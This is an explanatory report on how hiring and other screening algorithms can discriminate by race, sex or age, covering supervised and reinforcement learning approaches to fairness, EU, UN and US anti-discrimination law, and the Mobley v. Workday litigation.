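# Discrimination by protected attribute in learning algorithms, and the use of reinforcement learning to pursue fairness

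## How learning systems make decisions about people

A learning system is a computer program that derives its rule for making decisions from data instead of following a rule that somebody wrote out in full. Employers use learning systems to choose whom to interview, lenders to decide who gets a loan, and advertising platforms to decide who sees an advert for a flat. Any of these systems can treat people worse because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which anti-discrimination law forbids worse treatment. Researchers have tried many ways of preventing this, including reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system makes decisions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. It suits problems such as hiring, where a decision made now changes what happens later.

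One invented example illustrates most of the ideas. A firm has 1,000 applicants and 230 interview places, so it can interview 23 per cent of them. Of the applicants, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B, and the groups differ in a protected attribute (A might be men and B women). The recruiters don't have time to read every résumé carefully, so they let a program do the first sift. Such screening is common. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), an economic study of résumé screening, cites a 2021 survey in which 94 per cent of employers in the US, the UK and Germany used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates.

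### Predicting from past records

The usual way to build the program is supervised learning, which means fitting a model to past cases with known outcomes. The firm collects the records of people it interviewed in earlier years. Each record has features (degree, years of experience, previous employers) and a label (whether the interview led to a hire). A training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model then estimates the chance of a hire for each of the 1,000 new résumés, and the firm interviews the 230 people with the highest estimates.

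Most commercial hiring tools probably work like this. Vendors rarely publish their methods, so nobody can be sure, but Li and colleagues found no report in industry surveys of a firm using the exploratory methods described below.

Supervised learning can pick up patterns that a hurried recruiter would miss. It assumes that the same features will go with the same outcomes for next year's applicants as for the people in the records. When the records include few similar people, the estimate is weak, and a ranking based only on estimated chance does not account for that. A candidate whose estimate of 10 per cent comes from eight similar past candidates gets the same rank as one whose estimate of 10 per cent comes from 2,000.

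### Acting, scoring and adjusting

Reinforcement learning starts from the decision and its consequences. Its vocabulary is small, and every term has a counterpart in the interview example.

The *state* is the information available at the moment of decision. For the firm, this includes at least the applicant's résumé. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, simulated a company that builds a team one applicant at a time. Their state contains both the applicant and the current make-up of the team, since a fifth statistician may be less useful than the first. The *action* is what the system does in that state. The simulated company can hire or reject the applicant, while the firm can interview or reject them.

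A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Interview anyone whose estimated chance of being hired is above 12 per cent" is a policy, and so is choosing interviewees by lot. Training changes the policy based on results.

The *reward* is the number that the system receives after an action. Li and colleagues define the firm's payoff as 1 for an interview that leads to a hire and 0 for one that does not, minus the cost of the interview in both cases. An applicant whom the firm does not interview counts as 0. If an interview costs a twentieth of what a hire is worth, a successful interview brings a reward of 0.95 and an unsuccessful one brings −0.05. Cimpean and colleagues instead use a "goodness score" between −1 and 1 that estimates how much a candidate's skills would improve the company.

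Both rewards measure only the firm's benefit, not how the applicants fare, and a reinforcement learning system optimises only its reward. In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) point out that it is easy to construct a system that performs as well as possible by its own measure but produces unacceptable results by any measure of fairness. If the firm cares about how group B fares, someone has to include that in the definition of the problem.

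The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time. Usually later rewards count for less, by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, written γ. The return from time $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$. With γ = 0 the system is completely short-sighted and only the immediate reward counts. With γ close to 1 the distant future counts for almost as much as the present. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview, gives the example of a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps: at γ = 0.99 it is worth 0.86 today, and if it takes 17 steps it is worth 0.84. Another way to read the number, also in Murphy, is as a guess about how long the process will last. A discount factor of 0.9 per hiring round amounts to assuming a one-in-ten chance that each round is the last.

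The choice of γ can determine which policy is best. Suppose the firm runs three hiring rounds, each with 230 interviews, and compares two policies (the figures are made up). The cautious policy interviews only people with familiar backgrounds. One interview in ten leads to a hire, about the rate at the firm that Li and colleagues studied, so each round produces 23 hires and a reward of 23 − 11.5 = 11.5. The other policy gives 30 of the 230 places in the first round to people with backgrounds that the firm has rarely interviewed. That round produces three fewer hires, and its reward is only 8.5. But the firm learns that one of those backgrounds is a good source of recruits, and the next two rounds produce 26 hires each, for a reward of 14.5 per round.

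| Discount factor | Return, familiar backgrounds only | Return, 30 places for unfamiliar backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 20.1 | 19.4 |
| 0.9 | 31.2 | 33.3 |

The policies are equally good for the firm at a discount factor of about 0.62. Below that, the firm does better to stay with what it knows, and above it, the firm does better to conduct the 30 experimental interviews. The calculation does not consider group B. If B applicants happen to be common among the unfamiliar backgrounds, some of them get interviews that the cautious policy would have denied them, only because the firm gave more weight to future results.

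### Learning only about the people it interviews

Those 30 interviews are an example of *exploration*, which means choosing an option partly to learn how good it is. *Exploitation* means choosing whatever looks best on present knowledge. The firm needs some of each, because if it only exploits, it may never discover good candidates outside its usual pool, and if it only explores, it wastes interviews on people it has good reason to think unsuitable.

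Exploration matters in hiring because the firm sees interview results only for the 230 people it interviewed. Some of the other 770 would have been excellent, but the firm will never find out which ones. Economists call this the selective labels problem. If the model underrates applicants from group B, the firm interviews few of them and so collects little evidence that could correct the mistake.

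Retraining the supervised model after every round helps less than one might expect. The supervised model that Li and colleagues tested received new results as they came in, which improved its estimates for the kinds of people it selected. But it still selected people only on their estimated chances, without considering what the firm could learn from interviewing them. Given the two applicants at 10 per cent, an exploring policy would select the one whose estimate rests on eight past cases, because the firm would learn more from that interview. The difference can be large in practice. On one Fortune 500 company's records, the exploring program selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm's recruiters had, while the supervised one selected fewer.

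The standard model for this situation is the *contextual bandit*. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to find out which one pays best by spending money on them. In the contextual version, each turn comes with some information, called the context. For the firm, the context is an applicant's résumé, the "arms" are interviewing and not interviewing, and the reward is the payoff described above. The system receives a case, acts, and learns the result of that action only.

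A contextual bandit is also restricted to settings where the action has no effect on which cases come up later. The firm's knowledge changes from round to round, but its decisions do not affect who applies.

### Changing who applies next

That restriction is convenient, but it probably doesn't hold for hiring. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo (2017), in *Leaning Out*, studied recruitment for executive jobs and found that women are less likely than men to consider another job with an employer that has rejected them. Rejection put men off too, but the effect was more than 1.5 times as strong in women, according to *How to stop women leaning out*, a London Business School article about the same research.

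The example can show the effect of a ratio of that size, with A as men and B as women. If the firm interviews 23 per cent of each group, it rejects 616 men and 154 women. If 10 per cent of the rejected men and 15 per cent of the rejected women never apply again, and everybody else does, the next round has about 738 men and 177 women. The women's share falls from 20 per cent to 19.3 per cent. The change is small, but rejection is routine in working life and the loss repeats with every round.

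The sum leaves out new applicants, among other things, and a gap in reapplication may not always matter this much. *Reject and resubmit* (Fernandez-Mateo, 2023) formally analyzes the conditions under which the gap adds to women's under-representation. Still, a model that fixes the applicant pool in advance cannot represent the effect.

A *Markov decision process* can model how a decision made now affects later ones. The present state and the action taken determine the probability of each possible next state and reward. "Markov" refers to the requirement that the state contain everything from the past that bears on the future. For a firm that hires every year, the state would therefore have to include more than one résumé, perhaps how many people from each group are still willing to apply, or how many the firm turned away last year. The action would be a choice about the whole hiring round,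 and it would affect next year's applicant pool. A policy that looks good for a single round may then have a poor return over many rounds, because it drives away people the firm will later want.

A single round of hiring is also a series of linked decisions. Cimpean and colleagues note that it typically involves résumé screening and perhaps several interviews, and that unfairness at one stage can carry over to the next. For example, an applicant wrongly rejected at résumé screening never meets an interviewer who might have noticed the mistake.

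The firm does not know exactly how applicants respond to its decisions, so it cannot calculate the best policy by classical optimisation. Gajane and colleagues make this the main reason for using reinforcement learning, which can improve a policy by interacting with a world that nobody has fully described. I would add that their argument implies the case is weaker when applicants respond less to decisions. Where applicants do not respond and the records are plentiful and sound, a supervised model is enough and is easier to use.

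Systems that learn by trial and error often perform poorly at first, and in hiring their early errors affect real applicants. Researchers therefore do much of the training in simulators or on old records. Cimpean and colleagues, for instance, generated artificial applicants from statistics on the Belgian population. The quality of a policy trained in a simulator depends on how accurately the simulator models people's behavior.

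### Two things called fairness

Research on "fair reinforcement learning" covers two largely unrelated subjects, which Gajane and colleagues call societal and non-societal fairness.

Societal fairness means removing societal bias from a system's decisions. Societal bias has been defined as "unfavorable treatment of people due to their membership to certain demographic groups". A protected attribute, such as race, gender or age, defines these groups, and international legislation prohibits discrimination on these attributes. Such bias can arise in hiring, face recognition and recommendation systems.

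Non-societal fairness means following a rule for dividing resources. Much of this work concerns computer networks, where fairness often means dividing bandwidth fairly among flows of data (Reuel and Ma, 2024, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*). For example, when four people watch videos over one connection, the program that divides the capacity should not leave one of them with a frozen picture. Other work deals with road traffic and mobile-phone signals. None of this involves race or sex, so a perfectly even split of bandwidth has no bearing on the firm's 230 interviews.

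The line between societal and non-societal bias is a little blurred. Gajane and colleagues count a study of vaccine allocation as societal, although the people in it may be at higher risk because of their age, which is a protected attribute, or because of their position in a network of contacts, which is not. The distinction still matters when judging claims about what the field has achieved, because a success in video streaming is no evidence that the same method would reduce discrimination in hiring. When they surveyed the field in 2022, concern about societal bias motivated most of the theory, but practical work on it lagged behind.

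The rest of this report covers only societal fairness. In the interview example, the definition applies if B is women and the firm rejects women it would have interviewed had they been men. It would not apply if A and B were people who sent their forms in the morning and in the afternoon, however arbitrary the gap between them. Some cases are harder because the meaning of "due to" is unclear. For example, a model that never receives an applicant's sex can still reject far more women than men, and one has to consult the law to determine whether that is treatment due to sex.

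## What international law counts as discrimination

Later texts have drawn on the definitions in two United Nations treaties. The *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* (1965), in force since 1969, defines discrimination as any distinction between people based on race, colour, descent, or ethnic or national origin that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing their equal enjoyment of human rights in public life. The *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women* (1979) uses almost the same wording for distinctions based on sex.

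The word "or" matters for learning systems because a hiring program can have the effect of shutting women out even if the people who built it had only good purposes. "Effect" does not cover every difference in results, though. In 1993 the committee that monitors the racial discrimination convention said it looks for an "unjustifiable disparate impact" on a racial group, so a rule that affects groups differently may not count as discrimination if there is a good enough reason for it.

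The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a general human rights treaty of 1966, has a wider ban. Article 26 requires the law to prohibit discrimination on any ground. Its examples include sex, race, religion, language, political opinions, social origin and property, and the list ends with "other status", which leaves it open. "Ground" is the treaties' word for a protected attribute. The Covenant does not define discrimination, so the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors it, wrote a definition in 1989, in General Comment 18, by merging those in the two conventions. The Committee added that a difference in treatment is not discrimination if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate.

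These treaties bind states, so an applicant whom the example firm rejects cannot sue it under the Covenant. But states that ratify the two conventions promise to stop discrimination by private organisations too, and they mostly do this through national employment law. The United States ratified the Covenant and the racial discrimination convention with a declaration that its courts cannot apply them directly. It signed the women's convention in 1980 but has never ratified it.

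In Europe, Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans discrimination on an open list of grounds much like the Covenant's. It applies only in combination with another right in the Convention, such as the right to education or to respect for private life. Since the Convention contains no right to a job, Article 14 applies to hiring only occasionally. A later protocol removes the need for a link to another right, but fewer than half of the member states have ratified it.

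EU directives affect private firms much more directly, because member states must write them into national law, which binds private employers. Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin in work, education, social protection, and goods and services, including housing. Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. Separate directives with matching definitions cover sex.

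The newest text is the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024. Article 10 obliges states to make sure that the development and use of AI systems respect equality and the bans on discrimination that already bind those states, and commits them to measures against existing inequalities. It does not add a new definition of discrimination. The convention leaves each state some choice in how it deals with private companies. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members.

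| Text | Protected attributes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UN convention on racial discrimination | Race, colour, descent, national or ethnic origin | States that ratify it |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | Sex | States that ratify it |
| Covenant, Article 26 | Open list | States that ratify it |
| European Convention, Article 14 | Open list | The 46 Council of Europe states, within the scope of other Convention rights |
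| Directive 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | EU states, and through their laws employers, landlords and other providers |
| Directive 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | EU states, and through their laws employers |
| Convention on AI, Article 10 | Those in existing law | States that ratify it |

### Direct discrimination

Under the EU directives, an employer discriminates directly if, because of a protected attribute, it treats one person less favourably than it treats, has treated or would treat another in a comparable situation. Losing an interview is enough to count as less favourable treatment. The other person, called the comparator, can be hypothetical, because the test covers how the employer would treat someone. A woman can therefore argue that the firm would have interviewed a man with her résumé, even if no such man applied.

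The link does not require hostility or even fault. A Dutch training centre considered Elisabeth Dekker the best candidate for a job but turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not refund her sick pay. All the other candidates were women. In 1990 the EU Court of Justice still found direct sex discrimination, because only women can be turned down for being pregnant, and held the employer liable whether or not it was at fault. US law on disparate treatment, the close equivalent of direct discrimination, does require proof that the employer acted because of the attribute, but good intentions do not excuse an employer that openly uses sex as a criterion.

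Now suppose the firm's screening program never receives an applicant's sex but marks people down for gaps in their careers. Women have more such gaps on average, largely because they do more of the childcare. This is probably not direct discrimination, because a woman with a two-year gap should be compared with a man who has the same gap, and the program marks him down by the same amount.

It could become direct discrimination in at least two ways. If the program picks out maternity leave in particular, the case looks like Dekker's. If somebody chose the feature because it would keep women out, its neutral wording is no protection. The Court considered a similar question in a 2015 case about CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company. In a mostly Roma district, CHEZ had put its meters on poles six or seven metres up, too high for customers to read, while meters elsewhere hung at about 1.7 metres.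 Its rule mentioned only the place, not an ethnic group. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin, and left that question of fact to the Bulgarian court.

That question is harder to answer for a learned model. When a model uses career gaps because they improved its predictions in training, no person chose that criterion, and it's unclear whose reasons a court should examine. Claimants will often find it easier to argue indirect discrimination, which does not depend on why a criterion was chosen.

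### Indirect discrimination

Indirect discrimination also has three parts in the directives. A rule or practice appears neutral, it puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage compared with others, and the employer cannot justify it as an appropriate and necessary means of pursuing a legitimate aim.

The European Court of Human Rights, a different court that applies the European Convention, took a similar view in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* in 2007. Czech schools used psychological tests to decide which children to send to special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. All children took the same tests, but Roma children were sent to the special schools in hugely disproportionate numbers as a result. The Court accepted statistics as evidence, held that the families did not have to prove intent to discriminate, and found a violation of Article 14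 together with the right to education.

The career-gap program fits the definition well. Suppose it rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year, which removes 10 per cent of the 800 men and 35 per cent of the 200 women (invented figures). That leaves 720 men and 130 women for 230 interviews. If the remaining men and women are selected at the same rate, about 195 men and 35 women get an interview.

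The selection rate is 24.4 per cent for men and 17.5 per cent for women, so a woman's chance of selection is about 72 per cent of a man's. US federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact. EU law has no fixed threshold, but a gap of this size in a large pool would be hard to dismiss as trivial or due to chance.

So the outcome depends on whether the firm can justify the rule. The firm might reply that it needs people whose skills are up to date. That is a legitimate aim, but the firm would have to show that the rule serves it. The rule doesn't if the firm's own records show that people who return from a break do the job as well as anyone else. If they do somewhat worse on average, the rule may still be unnecessary, because the firm could test everyone's skills instead of guessing at them from dates on a résumé. A model's accuracy is relevant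 evidence here only if the model predicts something the firm legitimately needs. If it predicts whether past recruiters would have hired someone, and those recruiters disliked career gaps, its accuracy shows only that it has learned to reproduce their preference.

Applicants rarely know any of these numbers. The directives help by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, the EU Court of Justice applied the same principle to a pay system that employees could not understand. If women earned less on average, the employer had to show that the system was not discriminatory. That reasoning seems to apply to an opaque ranking program too. But in the 2012 case of Galina Meister, a software engineer whom a German company had twice declined to interview, the Court held that a rejected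 applicant has no right to know who got the job. A court may still count an employer's refusal to disclose anything as one fact against the employer.

### When the statistics are accurate

Insurers used to charge men and women different prices, and had figures showing that women live longer on average and that young women have fewer serious car accidents than young men. An EU directive of 2004 banned sex discrimination in goods and services but let member states exempt insurance where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exemption. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from 21 December 2012, without requiring proof that the insurers' statistics were wrong.

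The Court ruled on narrow grounds. It reasoned that the directive itself treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the Court, went further, arguing that sex was a stand-in for habits and circumstances that insurers could look at directly, even if that was harder. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, insurers may still charge more for powerful cars, although more men than women drive them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

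The interview program therefore could not mark women down for their sex, even if the firm's records correctly showed that women left after three years on average and men after four. The firm could use a feature that is directly relevant to length of service, if that feature passes the test for indirect discrimination.

### Age, and the varying list of attributes

The Covenant's list does not include age, but the Human Rights Committee has treated it as an "other status". *Love v. Australia* (2003) concerned airline pilots who had to retire at 60. The Committee accepted that an age distinction without reasonable and objective criteria could be discrimination, but found that safety justified the retirement rule.

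EU law lists age as a protected attribute but protects it less strictly than race or sex. Direct discrimination by race or sex at work is lawful only under narrow exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job. For age, Article 6 of Directive 2000/78 also lets member states allow direct differences in treatment that pursue a legitimate aim, such as employment policy, by appropriate and necessary means. Compulsory retirement can be lawful in the EU under this exception.

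Two cases about physical fitness show how closely the Court examines the demands of the job. In 2010 it accepted a maximum recruitment age of 30 for firefighters in Germany, on evidence that very few people over 45 were fit enough to fight fires. In 2014 it rejected the same limit for local police in the Spanish city of Oviedo, whose work was less demanding and whose recruits took a fitness test anyway. A program that uses age to predict fitness, or any other quality, would face the same objection whenever the employer could measure that quality directly.

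There is no UN convention on the rights of older people, although the Americas and Africa have regional treaties. In April 2025 the UN Human Rights Council agreed to set up a working group of governments to draft a convention. States have not yet adopted a text, and doing so may take a while, since the UN's disability convention took five years from the creation of its drafting committee to adoption.

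Legal protection for other attributes also varies. Directive 2000/43 applies to a landlord's program that rejects tenants because of their ethnic origin. Directive 2000/78 covers only work, so it does not apply if the program rejects tenants because of their age. Developers therefore can't use one list of protected attributes for every product in every country.

### Unequal effects in US law

The US rule against indirect discrimination is older than the EU directives, and the federal government is now trying to narrow it. The rule comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the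 Supreme Court held that the requirements were still unlawful because Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, applies to the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. EU law places this last burden on the employer, who must show that the means were necessary. The 1991 act also lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis, which could matter a great deal for learning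 systems.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Paul, Weiss, *New York State and City Employment Law Update*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026 the department's legal advisers, the Office of Legal Counsel, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional.

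The Office of Legal Counsel argues, in outline, that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so in its view an employer who fears liability for unequal results has a reason to watch the racial balance and adjust it, which means treating people differently by race. The government may not discriminate by race or pressure private employers to do so. To avoid striking down the statute, the Office therefore reads disparate impact as a tool for uncovering hidden intent, and would impose liability only where the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

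Three changes follow from this reading. Selection procedures count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, and "necessity" means little more than usefulness. Applicants must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. They must also produce an alternative that works just as well for the employer, including on cost.

Under that standard, the career-gap rule would almost certainly be allowed, because it has a plausible connection with the job and giving 1,000 people a skills test would cost more than applying the rule. Under the 1978 guidelines, the firm would have needed a validation study, meaning evidence that the rule predicts performance. The memo's complaint that the paperwork was daunting has some merit, since one kind of study alone had 34 "essential" requirements.

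The best support for the constitutional argument comes from a 2015 housing case, in which the Supreme Court warned of "serious constitutional questions" if liability rested solely on a statistical disparity. But the Court upheld disparate-impact claims in that case. Neither Griggs nor the 1978 guidelines made a disparity unlawful by itself, since an employer could always defend a practice by showing it was related to the job, so the disagreement is over how good the employer's reason has to be.

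Griggs is an awkward precedent for the memo because Duke Power lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. According to the memo, that finding was doubtful and the risk of intentional discrimination at the company was serious. The Supreme Court did not give that reason for its decision, though it may well be historically accurate. The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the memo ignores more than fifty years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991, and adds that only Congress can change the statute.

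The memo guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, so applicants and states can still sue. Federal enforcement has still changed quickly. The EEOC withdrew two documents nearly 40 years old on 30 June, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In December it approved a final rule rescinding its guidelines on selection procedures, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) from SHRM, the human-resources association. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how hard it is for employers to decide whether to keep checking their hiring tests for unintended bias.

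Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New York amended its human rights law in December 2025 so that a practice can be discriminatory "even if such a practice was not motivated by discriminatory intent", as quoted in Hall's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and that no less discriminatory alternative would meet the business need, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Adds Explicit Disparate Impact Claim to Job Bias Law* (2025). New York therefore divides the burden of proof much as the EU does.

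New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules in the same month, covering employment, housing and lending, with guidance on AI (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD*, 2025). According to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026), a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim since 1 October 2026. A firm that recruits nationwide could therefore use a program that satisfies the federal government and still lose a discrimination case over it in New York.

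### Positive action

If the firm discovers that its program selects too few women, the obvious fix is to give the program each person's sex and have it compensate. This is a form of positive action, usually called affirmative action in the US. Under both UN conventions, temporary special measures to bring about equality are not discrimination, provided they end once they have achieved their aim. EU and US courts have set tighter limits.

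The EU's limits come from a series of cases about public-sector jobs. A law in the German city-state of Bremen gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half the posts. Eckhard Kalanke, who lost a promotion under this law, challenged it, and in 1995 the EU Court of Justice ruled that absolute and unconditional priority went too far. Two years later, in *Marschall*, the Court accepted a similar law from North Rhine-Westphalia that gave women priority unless reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The authorities had to assess every candidate objectively, so the preference was not automatic.

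In 2000 the Court made two more rulings relevant to screening. It rejected a Swedish rule that could give a professorship to a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. But in *Badeck*, a case from the German state of Hesse, it allowed employers to guarantee interviews to women who met all the requirements, in sectors where women were under-represented. An interview lets someone compete for a job but doesn't decide who gets it, so employers have more freedom to give women preference at that stage.

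The career-gap rule gave women 35 interviews, instead of the 46 they would have had at equal rates. If women are under-represented in the jobs, *Badeck* offers some support for inviting another 11 qualified women. A program that also made the hiring decisions and broke every tie in favour of women would conflict with *Kalanke*. Having a person review each tie might satisfy *Marschall*, but only if the reviewer can change the result in practice. It's also unclear what counts as a tie when the program scores people to four decimal places. An employer would have to decide how small a difference in score is meaningless, and defend that choice.

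US law is stricter, especially about race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ended race-conscious admissions of the kind that Harvard and the University of North Carolina practised. In employment, which that case did not cover, two older decisions, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), still permit some voluntary plans to correct an imbalance. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings have fatally undercut these decisions, but the Supreme Court has not overruled either.

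In 1991 Congress also amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race or sex. A screening program that adds points for Black applicants or sets a lower threshold for women would very likely break this rule if a court regarded the program as an employment test.

Changing the design of a program is legally safer than changing its results. In *Ricci*, the Court noted that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to everyone. By that logic, a firm could compare several models that never use race and pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably object even then, because it considers a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. It relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent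 from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school-admissions case, so this view is far from settled law. If courts accepted it, much of the research on fair learning systems would be difficult to use in American hiring, since its stated purpose is to reduce a gap between groups.

Exploration is a borderline case. A program like the one Li and colleagues tested gives extra weight to unfamiliar backgrounds in order to learn about them, rather than to balance groups. But if race is one of the features that make a background count as unfamiliar, some applicants gain or lose points because of race, whatever the program's purpose.

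### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched test of these rules on hiring software is a lawsuit in California. Workday sells personnel software that helps employers sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after repeated rejections by employers that use its software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of disparate impact proceed. It also held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, which Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) calls the threshold issue. If that holding stands, both employers and their software suppliers will have reason to check the products.

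In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally let people with similar age discrimination claims join the case as a "collective", a group that each person must opt into. It reasoned that Workday's recommendation system was a single policy that affected all of them. Workday could still challenge the grouping after both sides had gathered evidence.

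The age claims fall under a separate federal statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. This helps them, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left that statute out of its memo on the grounds that the Constitution does not treat age like race. However, two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that the act lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, which weakens the claims. Workday sought an early appeal on whether the claim is viable, and the parties finished arguing over that request in April 2026, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

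On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin gave the plaintiffs another legal basis for their case by letting claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead. Applicants in other states can rely on that law too, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) quotes the judge to the same effect, and Claims Journal carried a report by Daniel Wiessner of Reuters, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

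The judge also revived a disability claim by a woman with asthma who had survived cancer. According to HR Dive, her revised complaint connects the rejections to screening on patterns of medical leave, treatment and recovery. This is the same problem as screening on career gaps, except that the protected attribute is disability instead of sex.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two court filings that Workday made on 10 November 2026. One opposes the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. The other asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says that it only supplies the software and made none of the disputed hiring decisions. It argues that, for most of the people in the collective, there is no evidence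 that its AI features ever scored or ranked them, and that each customer turns on and configures the features separately.

Workday's stronger arguments are that someone the software never scored has no claim against it, and that a tool that works differently at each employer is harder to call a single policy. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcome in sworn statements, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence because people join a lawsuit like this after employers reject or ignore them, so their statements could look the same even if the software had doubled the rejection rate for older applicants.

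A proper comparison needs the selection rates of older and younger applicants. The plaintiffs' expert could not calculate them because the data the parties exchanged contains no ages. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

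## Why race, sex and age are protected

The law mostly lets employers sort applicants by attributes such as exam results, typing speed and punctuality, but it restricts the use of a short list of others, including race, sex and age. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what the protected attributes have in common, and the disagreement affects how algorithms are judged. On some accounts, a program without prejudices cannot wrong anyone by discriminating, though the people who use it can. On others, a selection rule can be objectionable even if every prediction behind it is accurate.

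### The argument from responsibility

The most familiar explanation is that a person's prospects should depend only on what they chose or can control, and nobody chooses or controls their race, sex or age. This argument applies to learning systems as well as recruiters because it concerns what a decision is based on, not the decision-maker's state of mind.

If the law protected only attributes that people cannot choose, its list would be different. People convert to religions and abandon them, yet most anti-discrimination laws protect religion. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, points out that people can change some attributes but that it would be unreasonable to expect them to do so to escape discrimination. Pregnancy is another such attribute. That seems right, but the argument then rests less on the absence of choice than on a judgement about which choices are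 too important for an employer to penalise.

Eye colour raises the opposite problem, since nobody chooses it and the law usually ignores it. One answer, from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, is that an attribute has to be *socially salient*, meaning that it affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. An employer who turns away people with green eyes is being silly, but the next employer, the landlord and the police won't care about their eyes. People rejected for their race often meet the same treatment elsewhere. (A rule against brown eyes would be another matter, because it would exclude some ethnic groups almost entirely.)

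Education is an even harder case, because people decide whether to study, but race and sex affect which schools they attend and what their teachers expect of them. If prospects should depend only on what people control, employers would have to ignore whatever part of a degree came from a good school. They would also have to ignore mathematical talent, which is largely unchosen, though hardly anyone wants to ban employers from considering it. A defender of the principle can sensibly reply that society should make up for unchosen disadvantages through schools and taxes while employers go on selecting for skill, but this doesn't explain why employers may use some unchosen attributes and not others.

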